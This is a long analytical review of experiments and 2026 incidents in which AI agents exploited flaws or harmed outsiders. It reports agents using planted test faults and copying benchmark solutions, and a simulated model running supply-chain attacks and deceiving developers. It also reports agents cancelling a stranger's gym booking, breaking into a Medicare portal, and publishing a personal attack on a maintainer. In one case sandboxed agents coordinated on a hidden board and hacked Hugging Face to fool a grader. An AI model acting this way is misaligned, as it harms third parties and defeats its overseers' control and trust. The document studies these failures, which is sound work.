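*Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) comes close to supplying the missing half of the comparison, though in a different setting. In about 10,000 trials with seven models, an agent had to write a short program, such as one that sorts a list, then run a set of tests and report its score. The tests contained a planted fault that let an agent get full marks by using a hidden file instead of writing correct code. The tasks were easy to solve honestly, and GPT-4.1, one of the seven models, solved every one without using the file.

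The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, always included the sentence "Always respect all rules and access policies." Mouzouni tested 37 versions of one other sentence in the prompt. With a plain prompt that described the agent as a software engineer, Claude Sonnet 4 used the planted fault in 0% to 2% of trials. This is consistent with an agent that takes shortcuts mainly when it can't otherwise finish the task.

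Mouzouni then gave Claude Sonnet 4 two other planted faults. One left a secret in the computer's environment settings, where a single command would reveal it. To exploit the other, the model had to find and understand a configuration file. The table gives the share of trials in which the model exploited each fault, with 50 trials per figure. In the puzzle prompt, Mouzouni told the model that there might be hidden clues. Capture the flag is a hacking contest in which players search for a hidden piece of text.

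| Planted fault | Plain prompt | Puzzle prompt | Capture-the-flag prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden file | 0% | 40% | 36% |
| Secret in environment settings | 8% and 16% in two runs | 68% | 80% |
| Configuration file | 0% | 2% | 4% |

Ease made a large difference. The exposed secret was the only fault that the model exploited under a plain prompt, in 12 of 100 trials, even though it had been told to respect the rules and had a simple, honest way to do the job. Blocked routes alone do not easily explain that result. That explanation could still be right if the model saw using the secret as slightly less work than writing the program, since no outsider stood to lose anything and the model had little reason to forgo the saving. An agent copying habits from text about hacking would behave the same way, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

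The percentages may also miscount exploits, because Mouzouni's software recorded one whenever an agent's command contained a word such as "override" or "bypass". Mouzouni argues that the true rates are probably higher, because an agent could exploit a fault without using those words. They could also be lower, because the software would count an agent as an exploiter even if it opened the hidden file, recognised what it was and left it alone, or intended to report it. Mouzouni acknowledges that the method cannot tell such cases apart and recommends that people read a sample of the records.

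None of these trials involved a third party. The planted faults were in a coding test on an isolated computer, and cheating produced a false score. The results are relevant to third-party harm only because they suggest how agents make choices, and Mouzouni says nobody yet knows whether the results carry over to faults that occur naturally.

### Puzzles, deadlines and bonuses

In the main trials, the puzzle prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of exploitation from almost zero to between 38% and 40%. The rate was 22% with a prompt mentioning that the project might contain hidden "easter eggs", meaning playful extras left by programmers, and 18% with an instruction to check for hidden files. Under the puzzle prompt, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the fault in 20% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 8% to 10%, and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in none. GPT-4.1 did not exploit it under any of the 37 prompts, a total of 1,850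 trials.

Mouzouni proposes that the wording changes what the agent takes its job to be. A file that fakes test results is irrelevant to a software engineer but a clue to a puzzle solver. Two other results fit this account. Telling the agent to list every file on the system produced no exploitation, so seeing the file was not enough. Describing the task as a coding challenge produced an exploitation rate of only 4%, so a competitive tone was not enough either. However, the puzzle sentence both called the task a puzzle and said that hidden clues might exist, and the trials cannot show which part mattered. Mouzouni also accepts that the wording might simply have made the model pay less attention to the rule.

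In one of the weaker effects, Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the fault in 10% to 16% of trials when the prompt said that other engineers had found creative shortcuts. This resembles a real incident in OpenAI's security test, where the agent quoted in the previous section reasoned that other agents were doing the same. However, Mouzouni's study gave the model only a sentence about its peers and did not include a group of agents that could watch one another.

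An operator could write something like the puzzle prompt without thinking about security, for example by asking a shopping agent to look for hidden deals. It is unclear whether that would have a similar effect on a real website, but the possibility is a reason for operators to test ordinary-sounding instructions before giving them to thousands of agents.

According to Mouzouni, nine of the twelve categories of prompt wording produced no detectable exploitation, although the study's table of categories marks only eight that way. The ninth is the instruction to explore broadly. The nine also include deadlines, a bonus for a perfect score, the threat of dismissal, and flattery about being an elite engineer.

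This seems to contradict Irregular, which lists urgent instructions among the causes of its agents' behaviour. The difference in the permitted route may explain this. Suppose success is worth 100, an honest attempt succeeds 99% of the time and takes effort valued at 1, and a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and takes effort valued at 2. After subtracting effort, the honest attempt is worth 98 and the shortcut 88. Doubling the reward raises these values to 197 and 178, so a bonus widens the honest attempt's lead from 10 to 19.

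When the permitted route works only 5% of the time, the effect reverses. In the earlier example, an agent that gave half weight to the outsider's loss of 200 would value using the flaw at 88 − 100 = −12 and keep to the permitted route, which was worth 4. Doubling the reward would raise the value of using the flaw to 178 − 100 = 78 and that of the permitted route to 9, so the same agent would use the flaw. A deadline or bonus that is harmless on a working website could therefore be dangerous on a faulty one.

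Mouzouni concludes that agents sort actions into those that belong to the task and those that don't, rather than weighing rules against temptations. The trials offered too little temptation to support such a general claim, because honest work already earned full marks. Repeating Irregular's first scenario with and without the urgent wording would be a better test, especially if the researchers also varied whether the agents' account could open the document.

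A small effect could also produce a zero in these results. Each prompt had 50 trials per model, and if the true exploitation rate were 5%, about one in thirteen such experiments would still record no exploitation. At that rate, an agent given a thousand tasks a day would average fifty exploits a day. Mouzouni puts the chance of detecting a 5% rate at only about 30% and accepts that the study rules out only larger effects.

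In some preliminary trials, Mouzouni left out the instruction to respect the rules and told Claude Sonnet 4 that it was someone who would do anything. The model exploited the flaw in 97% of trials when given the same task 30 times, but in 27% when given 30 different tasks. Other details of the two set-ups may have differed, so the task alone may not account for the whole gap. The result still suggests caution about experiments such as Truffle's, in which every run uses the same flaw, because a single task that happens to suit exploitation can make a model seem close to certain to misbehave.

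### General rules and specific ones

Except in those preliminary trials, Mouzouni's prompts always included the rule about access policies, yet the model still took the shortcut in up to 80% of trials when the shortcut was easy and the wording invited a search. More specific instructions worked better in another set of coding experiments. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) examined two benchmarks in which agents fix or extend open-source software. The official solution to such a task is often public, so an agent can pass by finding it online or in files on the computer, or by recalling it from its training data.

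Ludwig and colleagues, all at the chip company NVIDIA, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 113 from DeepSWE, three times each. The standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up the solution. With internet access, the agents tried to take a shortcut in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs on the first benchmark, depending on the model, and in 55.5% to 89.1% on the second. The researchers then added an instruction to work out the solution independently, which listed the forbidden sources. Shortcut attempts fell to 9.4% to 14.2% of runs on the first benchmark and 0.9% to 10.3% on the second.

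They also disconnected the agents from the internet while keeping the standard prompt. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this barely changed the rate of attempted shortcuts, which stayed between 58.7% and 91.0%, but it made many of the attempts fail. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share of runs with a successful shortcut fell from 79.2% to 34.0%. The new instruction changed what the agents tried to do, and brought that share down to 8.9% with the internet still connected. Disconnecting the agents also could not stop a model from recalling a solution it had seen in training.

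With the internet connected, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 89.6% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks at the first attempt under the standard prompt and 76.9% under the stricter one. On DeepSWE, where shortcuts had rarely helped, the difference was only 2.3 percentage points. A company that chooses its agents by comparing scores may therefore choose the one that takes the most shortcuts, and may find that the agent solves fewer tasks when told to stop taking them.

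The remaining attempts are hard to measure. The same three models judged every run, including their own, and a run counted as a shortcut if a majority classified it as one. On a sample of runs, human reviewers agreed with the models' judgments about attempts 87.8% of the time overall, and between 77% and 89% of the time under the stricter instruction. The resulting disagreement, over 11% to 23% of runs, is about as large as the attempt rates based on the models' judgments, or larger, so the true number of remaining attempts could be well above or below the published figure.

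These shortcuts harmed nobody outside the test. Downloading a public fix for public software is normal practice in a programming job, and it counts as misconduct here only because the benchmark is meant to measure unaided work. The high rates under the standard prompt should therefore not count as cases of agents breaking into systems. The large fall after the instruction is more relevant, because it suggests that many agents will respect a limit if the operator states it explicitly.

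This instruction may have worked so much better than Mouzouni's rule simply because a list of forbidden sources leaves less room for interpretation than a reminder to respect all policies. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither compared a general rule with a specific one in otherwise identical trials.

### Attacks on bystanders in a simulation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how models behave when their instructions define the scope and the permitted targets are difficult to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security evaluation from September in which several OpenAI models were allowed to attack certain practice systems. The simulation also contained software projects outside the scope of the test, and AISI recorded how often a model carried out a supply-chain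 attack on them, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs GPT-6 Astra also deceived the simulated developers who maintained the software.

Because the task was a hacking exercise, these figures are weak evidence of how an agent that books gym classes would behave. A model told to attack one system is already primed to treat attacks as part of the job, as in Mouzouni's capture-the-flag trials. But the victims in the simulation were bystanders with no part in the exercise, so in that respect it is closer to third-party harm than Irregular's scenarios are.

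AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block such activity, so the rates describe the model's own tendencies and not the product that customers use. The test conditions also made trouble likely. AISI drew on past incidents in designing its tests, and *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, a news report from Italy's Punto Informatico, says the model first received a summary of failed attempts, which had already used up the obvious routes. Rates are lower in evaluations that were not designed to provoke this behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI found irregularities in 10 of 122 runs of a test on the live internet, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that Anthropic counted three incidents in 141,006 runs.

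AISI then tightened the wording to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. According to Punto Informatico, the model sometimes justified this on the grounds that the attack was not dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it. A clear statement of scope is therefore not enough to reliably prevent such attacks, at least for this model with its safeguards off.

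GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a human. Asking is a good habit because an operator who answers properly could prevent some harm. But even a clear "yes" would not have authorized the attacks, because the person running a security test cannot give permission on behalf of the people who own other software. Similarly, the gym's customer had no authority over someone else's place on the waiting list.

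The three rates may differ because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were worse at completing an attack, not because OpenAI's models have become less considerate with each release. Neither of these two models ever asked for permission, which hardly suggests that they were more careful. A later AISI test of how well models could break into a well-defended simulated company network when told to do so supports this possibility. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

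Mouzouni found the opposite trend in OpenAI models. Across the five prompts most likely to cause trouble, the average rate fell from 9.2% for o4-mini, released in April 2025, to 6.8% for GPT-5-mini in August 2025 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini in March 2026. The rate was zero for the even smaller GPT-5.4-nano, released the same month. Mouzouni says better safety training could explain the results, but so could low ability, particularly for the nano model. These were small models doing easy programming tasks, whereas AISI tested much more powerful ones on a hard problem. Both trends could be real if training has taught models not to take simple planted shortcuts while their growing skill has made harder attacks possible.

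### Planted flaws and the suspicion of a test

Truffle, Irregular and Mouzouni all planted the flaws themselves, which raises the question of whether agents would find any on real websites. Capable agents can find a way in without planted flaws. In AISI's later test, the two newest models broke into a hardened network where AISI had planted no way in, though a set-up mistake, a fault in the network's router, gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

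That attack took far more time and money than any errand would justify. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. An agent looking for an article or a class would normally run out of time or budget long before that. The flaws most likely to matter on errands are those that are easy to exploit, such as a missing check or an exposed password, and Mouzouni's trials with the exposed secret suggest that agents also exploit these most readily.

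A model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is in a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its supply-chain results. It might avoid misconduct because it expects to be watched, or misbehave because it believes nothing is real. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, described in the previous section, are examples of the second effect. Anthropic reports that an older model carried on in some cases after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, whereas the newest one stopped when it realised this.

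Mouzouni tested the effect directly by telling Claude Sonnet 4 that it was in a sandbox and that nothing there was in live use. The model exploited the planted file in 2% of trials, no more than in some runs with the plain prompt. This is weak evidence that the belief makes no difference, because the model could complete the task honestly and so had little reason to use the file, whether or not it thought the environment was real. A more useful experiment would block the honest route and vary only what agents know about who owns the system.

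Truffle's mock sites may have been more convincing than most. In one example from the dataset, an agent requested a page at the real web address of Amazon's news site, but the reply came from a copy on the tester's own computer. If the agents trusted the addresses, they believed they were attacking the live websites of large companies. The error messages might have made a model suspicious, because they displayed database queries, which such companies' sites seldom do. The dataset records each request and final answer, which may not be enough to tell whether a given agent believed it was dealing with a real company.

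## Case reports: agents on errands and research tasks

The websites in the experiments were copies, so nobody lost anything real when an agent exploited them. In 2026, agents with ordinary tasks caused trouble on live websites belonging to a gym's software supplier, a university and several government bodies, and one agent attacked a volunteer programmer by name. Nobody controlled the conditions in these cases, and much of the evidence comes from people who had their own reasons to publish or withhold information.

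### The gym class

Andrew Bird, the user in the gym case, works for an Australian firm that sells AI products to businesses. He wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that popular classes filled up quickly and he was tired of refreshing the booking page, so he built an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 to do it for him. The agent found that the booking software did not properly check what each member was allowed to do, so the agent could book classes months before bookings were supposed to open and cancel other people's reservations.

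Bird wrote only that the agent *could* cancel a stranger's place. The news that it had done so came in August, when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) published a fuller account from him. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* both retell that account. Together with Bird's post, they give this sequence:

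1. Bird asked the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, to book classes that tended to fill up.
2. The agent reported that it had found a way to book far beyond the gym's normal limit.
3. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him up.
4. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. It told Bird that it had been testing whether the system would allow this, and that he was now third.
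5. Bird told the agent to put the person back. It replied that it couldn't and that the person would have to rejoin the list. It apologised and promised to leave other people's places alone.
6. Bird told the agent to write to the software supplier about the flaw, and it drafted an email.

Bird asked for bookings, an answer to a question, a reversal and an email. He did not ask the agent to look for flaws or to cancel anyone's place. His question is the hardest part to interpret, because people often phrase requests as questions, and he presumably hoped for more than a yes or no. But the agent could have told him that it could move him up only by cancelling someone else's place, then let him decide.

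The cancellation was also a poor way to help Bird. It moved him up by one on the list, as removing any of the three people ahead of him would have, and he still had no place in the class. The person who had been second gained more, by moving to the top. The agent described the cancellation as a test, and these results fit that description at least as well as they fit a plan to get Bird into the class.

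Nobody has explained why the agent could remove a person but not restore one. Bird mentioned that some of the software's operations checked authorization correctly. If adding someone to a list was one of those, that check would have stopped the agent from restoring the person, even though a missing check had let it remove them.

Reports disagree on whether the agent made any bookings beyond the limit. Axios reports that it did, whereas Tom's Hardware says the agent offered Bird the option, which is closer to his own wording. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* wrongly says that the agent took first place for Bird, although the agent told him he was third.

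Almost everything known about this case comes from Bird. His post names neither the gym nor the software supplier, so outsiders don't know whose records to ask for. The person who lost the place has not come forward and, as IBTimes UK points out, may never have learned why it disappeared. Bird later deleted the post and declined to be interviewed by the BBC. Bird himself learned of the cancellation from the agent's messages, and agents can misreport their actions.

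There are still good reasons to take the story seriously: missing authorization checks are common, and the removal of a stranger doesn't flatter Bird, who left it out of his first account. But he works in the industry and used the story to argue that agents are worth the broad permissions they need, despite the risk. His account is plausible and detailed, but it is weaker evidence than a booking log would be.

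### The Medicare statistics portal

The break-in at an Australian government portal is better confirmed, because both the government and OpenAI have acknowledged it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public information about medicines gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme and on pharmaceuticals.

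Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that acting prime minister Richard Marles said the agent reached both public and non-public files. Officials stressed that the portal contains no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were not affected. *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server of the national health system.

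These statements are compatible if the server belonged to the statistics service and not to the systems that handle patients' records or payments. That is the most likely reading, but according to the same report, few details of the break-in are public. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the harm was without knowing what the non-public files contained or what the agent left behind. The harm would be small if the agent only read unpublished totals a week early, for example, but could be serious if it read passwords for other systems.

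The obstacle at the portal is also unclear. On other websites, agents with similar tasks began probing for flaws after ordinary requests had failed, but the public statements do not establish that this happened at the portal.

Accounts also differ on how many Australian systems were involved:

- ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), from the American network of that name, refers to one website that an agent "infiltrated".
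- Mint describes incidents at two government services, the Medicare portal and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.
- Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, wrote that Albanese had announced the infiltration of several government websites.
- Сизов reports that, according to Albanese, agents tried to hack four government websites and succeeded at one.

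The last version, with four targets and one break-in, is the best supported and is consistent with most of the others. If it is right, ABC News counted the one success, and Mint described that success and one of the failures. Cable and colleagues' wording makes attempts sound like break-ins. The health institute is probably one of the four targets, since Cable and colleagues say their findings likely overlap with what Albanese announced, but this is unconfirmed.

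OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of this agent. Mint describes the model as being in training, while Albanese referred to an evaluation of how well models find information. Under either account, the break-in cannot be blamed on a careless member of the public who gave a capable product too much freedom. It also shows that third parties can be exposed to a model's behaviour before anyone decides to sell it. OpenAI did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in.

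### Attempts on public data

For a report published by Transluce, a non-profit research lab that specialises in AI oversight, Cable and colleagues searched the public records of urlquery.net, a free service that scans web addresses. Agents had been using the service to get round access restrictions. The researchers found three cases in which agents tried to hack a website after failing to get data in the ordinary way. None of the tasks was related to security.

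On 25 and 26 May, agents tried to get an archival photograph of a tuberculosis treatment centre from the University of New Mexico's digital library. Mint reports that after ordinary requests failed, they sent seven that probed for flaws, including attempts at SQL injection. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the seven worked. According to KANW's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* (2026), the university made its own enquiries, including with the company that hosts the collection, and also found no evidence of a breach.

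On 28 May, an agent looking for US education statistics ran into errors at Data USA, a free service that republishes government data. It then sent twelve requests that tried various exploits. There is no evidence that any of them worked.

On 20 and 21 June, the agents sought pharmaceutical data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that a firewall blocked their first requests and their exploitation attempts. They then downloaded the data file from another of the institute's servers. The file was public, but the agents bypassed the institute's controls against automated visitors.

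The word "hacked" needs care in this last case, because the agents tried and failed to exploit a flaw but did get a file they were after. KANW combines the two when it says that agents "hacked an Australian government website in June and acquired health data", and a reader could easily take "health data" to mean patients' records.

A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two more failed attempts, one on a US Department of Education site that publishes civil rights data and the other on Library and Archives Canada. The researchers described both as rudimentary and found no case in which agents had reached non-public information.

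The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Cable and colleagues cite shared targets, tactics and timing to link the attempts on Data USA and the health institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has publicly confirmed as its own. They don't make that direct link for the University of New Mexico. KANW nevertheless attributes all of it to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had contacted the university about the incident, which gives the attribution some support but doesn't quite amount to accepting responsibility.

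All five attempts failed, as far as the public records show. Those records could miss successful attempts, because urlquery.net lets account holders keep their scans private, and agents had tried to register an account there on 14 June. Agents could also have used other routes that left no trace on the service. The only confirmed break-in, at the Medicare portal, became public through OpenAI and the Australian government. Outside researchers are more likely to find clumsy failures than successes, so the five failures in their records are weak evidence of how often agents fail.

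The direct damage was slight. Cable and colleagues call the activity minor, and a busy website receives hostile requests every day. But the university still had to investigate, because it could not have known at the start that the activity would prove harmless. The third party bears the cost of investigating even when every attempt fails, and no one has reported that OpenAI offered to pay it.

The agents' earliest apparent use of urlquery.net, in November 2025, consisted of fairly simple lookups. By March 2026 they were finding ways round access limits, and by May and June they were trying exploits. Cable and colleagues say this progression is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. Training that rewards only finding an obscure number would produce this kind of progression through the mechanism described earlier, but so would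 a change of model or a harder set of questions. The researchers are also less confident that the November activity came from the same agents. OpenAI could settle whether the agents learned the behaviour in training by comparing the model's behaviour at different stages.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent harmed an outsider without using any security flaw. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. Willison (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to Jonas's personal blog, the post portrayed Shambaugh as an insecure elitist and drew on his public history as a contributor.

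The refusal followed the project's normal rules. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts with the same title as Willison's note, that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code. He had also written up this task as practice for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

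This case doesn't fit neatly into the definition of harm used so far, which depends on the agent acting without permission. The agent published on its own blog, and criticising Shambaugh's decision did not require his permission or in itself wrong him. The harm lay in the personal attack, which Shambaugh considers defamatory, and in the pressure it put on him to accept the code. No court has decided whether the attack was defamatory. Access controls would not have stopped the post, because any user may publish a blog.

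Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its post and not to his. That is one person's impression of scattered discussions, but it suggests that the agent's post affected what strangers thought of him. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The agent did not cause that error, but it created the story that Ars Technica covered carelessly, and Shambaugh had to correct both the post and the article.

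Public records confirm the main events, including the code the agent submitted, the refusal and the blog post, but they do not show whether the attack was the agent's own idea. Shambaugh considered that someone might have told the agent to write the post, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. He also considered that the idea might have come from its "soul" document, an instruction file that defines an OpenClaw agent's character and that the agent can edit. The default version includes advice such as "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", which an agent could take as encouragement to fight back.

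Shambaugh argued that it matters little whether someone ordered the agent to retaliate, since the agent went through with it either way and the target suffers just as much. That is true for the victim, but the distinction matters a lot for explaining harm without malicious instructions, because an agent ordered to retaliate would be a tool of harassment, like the criminals' agents described at the start.

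The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports in his fourth post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Leaving it on does not prove that anyone ordered the post, but it makes the operator more responsible for what the agent did afterward. The operator's account is also weak evidence that nobody ordered the post, because it is anonymous and comes from the person with the most to explain.

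### Comparing the cases

The table includes the five cases with enough detail to compare, along with the Medicare break-in.

| Case | Task | Obstacle | Step the agent took | Who bore the harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Book popular classes | Three people ahead on a waiting list | Cancelled a stranger's place | The person at the top of the list | The agent could not undo it |
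| Medicare portal | Research medicines | Not clearly reported | Reached non-public files and wrote files to a server | The Australian government | Staff can delete files, but nobody can undo the reading |
| New Mexico library | Find a photograph | Ordinary requests failed | Probed for flaws, apparently without success | The university, which had to investigate | No known damage to undo |
| Data USA | Find education statistics | Errors from the service | Probed for flaws, apparently without success | The service's owners, slightly | No known damage to undo |
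| Health institute | Find pharmaceutical data | A firewall | Failed to exploit a flaw, then got a public file from another server | The institute, whose controls it got round | Nobody can undo the download, but the file was already public |
| Matplotlib | Contribute code | A maintainer said no | Published a personal attack | Shambaugh | Removing the post would not change what readers already believed |

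In every case where the obstacle is known, the agent met it before taking the harmful step. This fits the idea that agents turn to flaws when the permitted route fails, but the sample may be misleading, because nobody has much reason to look at how an agent did a task when a flaw saved it some effort and its user got what he wanted. The gym agent got past the booking limit before the question about the waiting list came up, and nothing indicates that ordinary bookings had stopped working.

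The four obstacles were of different kinds. An error message could be a fault that the owner would be glad to have someone work around, while a firewall deliberately keeps certain visitors out. Shambaugh's refusal was a decision by a person with the authority to make it, and a waiting list is a rule for sharing something scarce. An agent that treats all four as technical problems will sometimes be right about the error message but usually wrong about the rest.

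Measuring how well a model can hack would have given little warning of who was harmed in these cases. Officials said the only confirmed break-in at a government system exposed no patient's records. The two identifiable people who lost something were the person on the waiting list, because of a cancellation that no check prevented, and Shambaugh, because of a blog post.

The cases also call for different precautions. A working authorization check would have protected the person on the waiting list whatever the agent tried. The New Mexico library and Data USA appear to have had adequate defences already, which left them only the work of dealing with unwanted requests. In the matplotlib case, the most obvious safeguard would have been to require a person to read the post before the agent could publish it.

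### How often, and what if the instructions had been clearer?

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm, because the share of harmful cases that people report is unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out ten million errands in a month and one harmful case reaches the news. If people report one harmful case in ten, there were ten such cases, or one in a million errands. If they report one in ten thousand, there were ten thousand, or one in a thousand errands.

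Reporting is probably patchy. The gym case became public because the agent told Bird what it had done and Bird chose to write about it. Shambaugh had a blog and an audience, which helped him publicize his case. Someone dropped from a waiting list without notice would probably blame the software or the gym. At least two of the Transluce cases also came from the same group of OpenAI agents within a month, so counting each as independent evidence would exaggerate how many kinds of agents behave this way.

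One case also cannot show whether the agent would have behaved differently if Bird had told it not to change anyone else's booking. Experiments by Ludwig and colleagues suggest that listing forbidden actions can prevent many shortcuts, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside the stated scope of a test. A reasonable user might not think to add such an instruction, since most people asking for help with a gym class do not expect their assistant to be able to remove other members.

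A researcher could investigate this by building a copy of the booking system that lacks the same check and asking the agent the same question several hundred times, half of them with the extra instruction. In a third set of runs, the researcher could ask the agent to change nothing and only report what was possible, which would show whether the ambiguity of Bird's question mattered. The results would apply to one model and one system, but they would show how often the agent acts this way and how the prompt affects it, which the original case cannot.

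Even a close copy of the matplotlib agent would be hard to make. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and server the agent ran on. The operator had also switched between models, and the agent could rewrite its own character file, so a researcher would first have to establish which model and instructions were in use on the day the agent wrote the post.

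## Case reports: security tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute told models to attack practice targets to measure how well the models could hack. In July and August 2026, they disclosed that some of the models had gone on to attack real organisations. These cases differ from those of the gym agent and the Medicare agent, which nobody had asked to break into anything.

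Because the models had been told to hack, their use of hacking techniques is not evidence of misconduct. The open question is why they attacked systems that belonged to outside organisations. The testers had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, and some runs lasted more than a day. But the victims had not agreed to any of this, and the records are much fuller than Bird's account of his exchanges with his agent, because the testers kept transcripts of the models' actions and the reasoning they wrote between them.

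### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. It became a target during ExploitGym, a security evaluation of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own software and used login details they had found exposed online.

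The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied parts of some private datasets, and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from logs.

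Some of those harmed were other users of the same services, as in the gym case. One agent downloaded a large private file from a Hugging Face user's account. Agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. For four days they stored stolen credentials and attack code in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

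OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how the attack spread. The three researchers, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

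The 700 agents that took part were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these experiments, but 58% of those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents already on the board before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This suggests that an agent that met the group was very likely to go along with it, although the agents that searched hard enough to find the board may already have been the ones most willing to break rules. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

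Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. However, they believed that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have handed in the answers they had.

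This account fits the evidence better than the explanation that the agents were searching for answers, because they already had the answers, but it still needs some caution. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI also set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information from the published version, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removals.

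People at OpenAI missed several chances to stop the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

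### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its 141,006 runs, where it found three incidents. All three came from exercises built by Irregular, the firm behind the MegaCorp scenarios. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it has not yet examined in as much depth.

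In the first case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. On 30 July, Anthropic described stolen credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In its September reassessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

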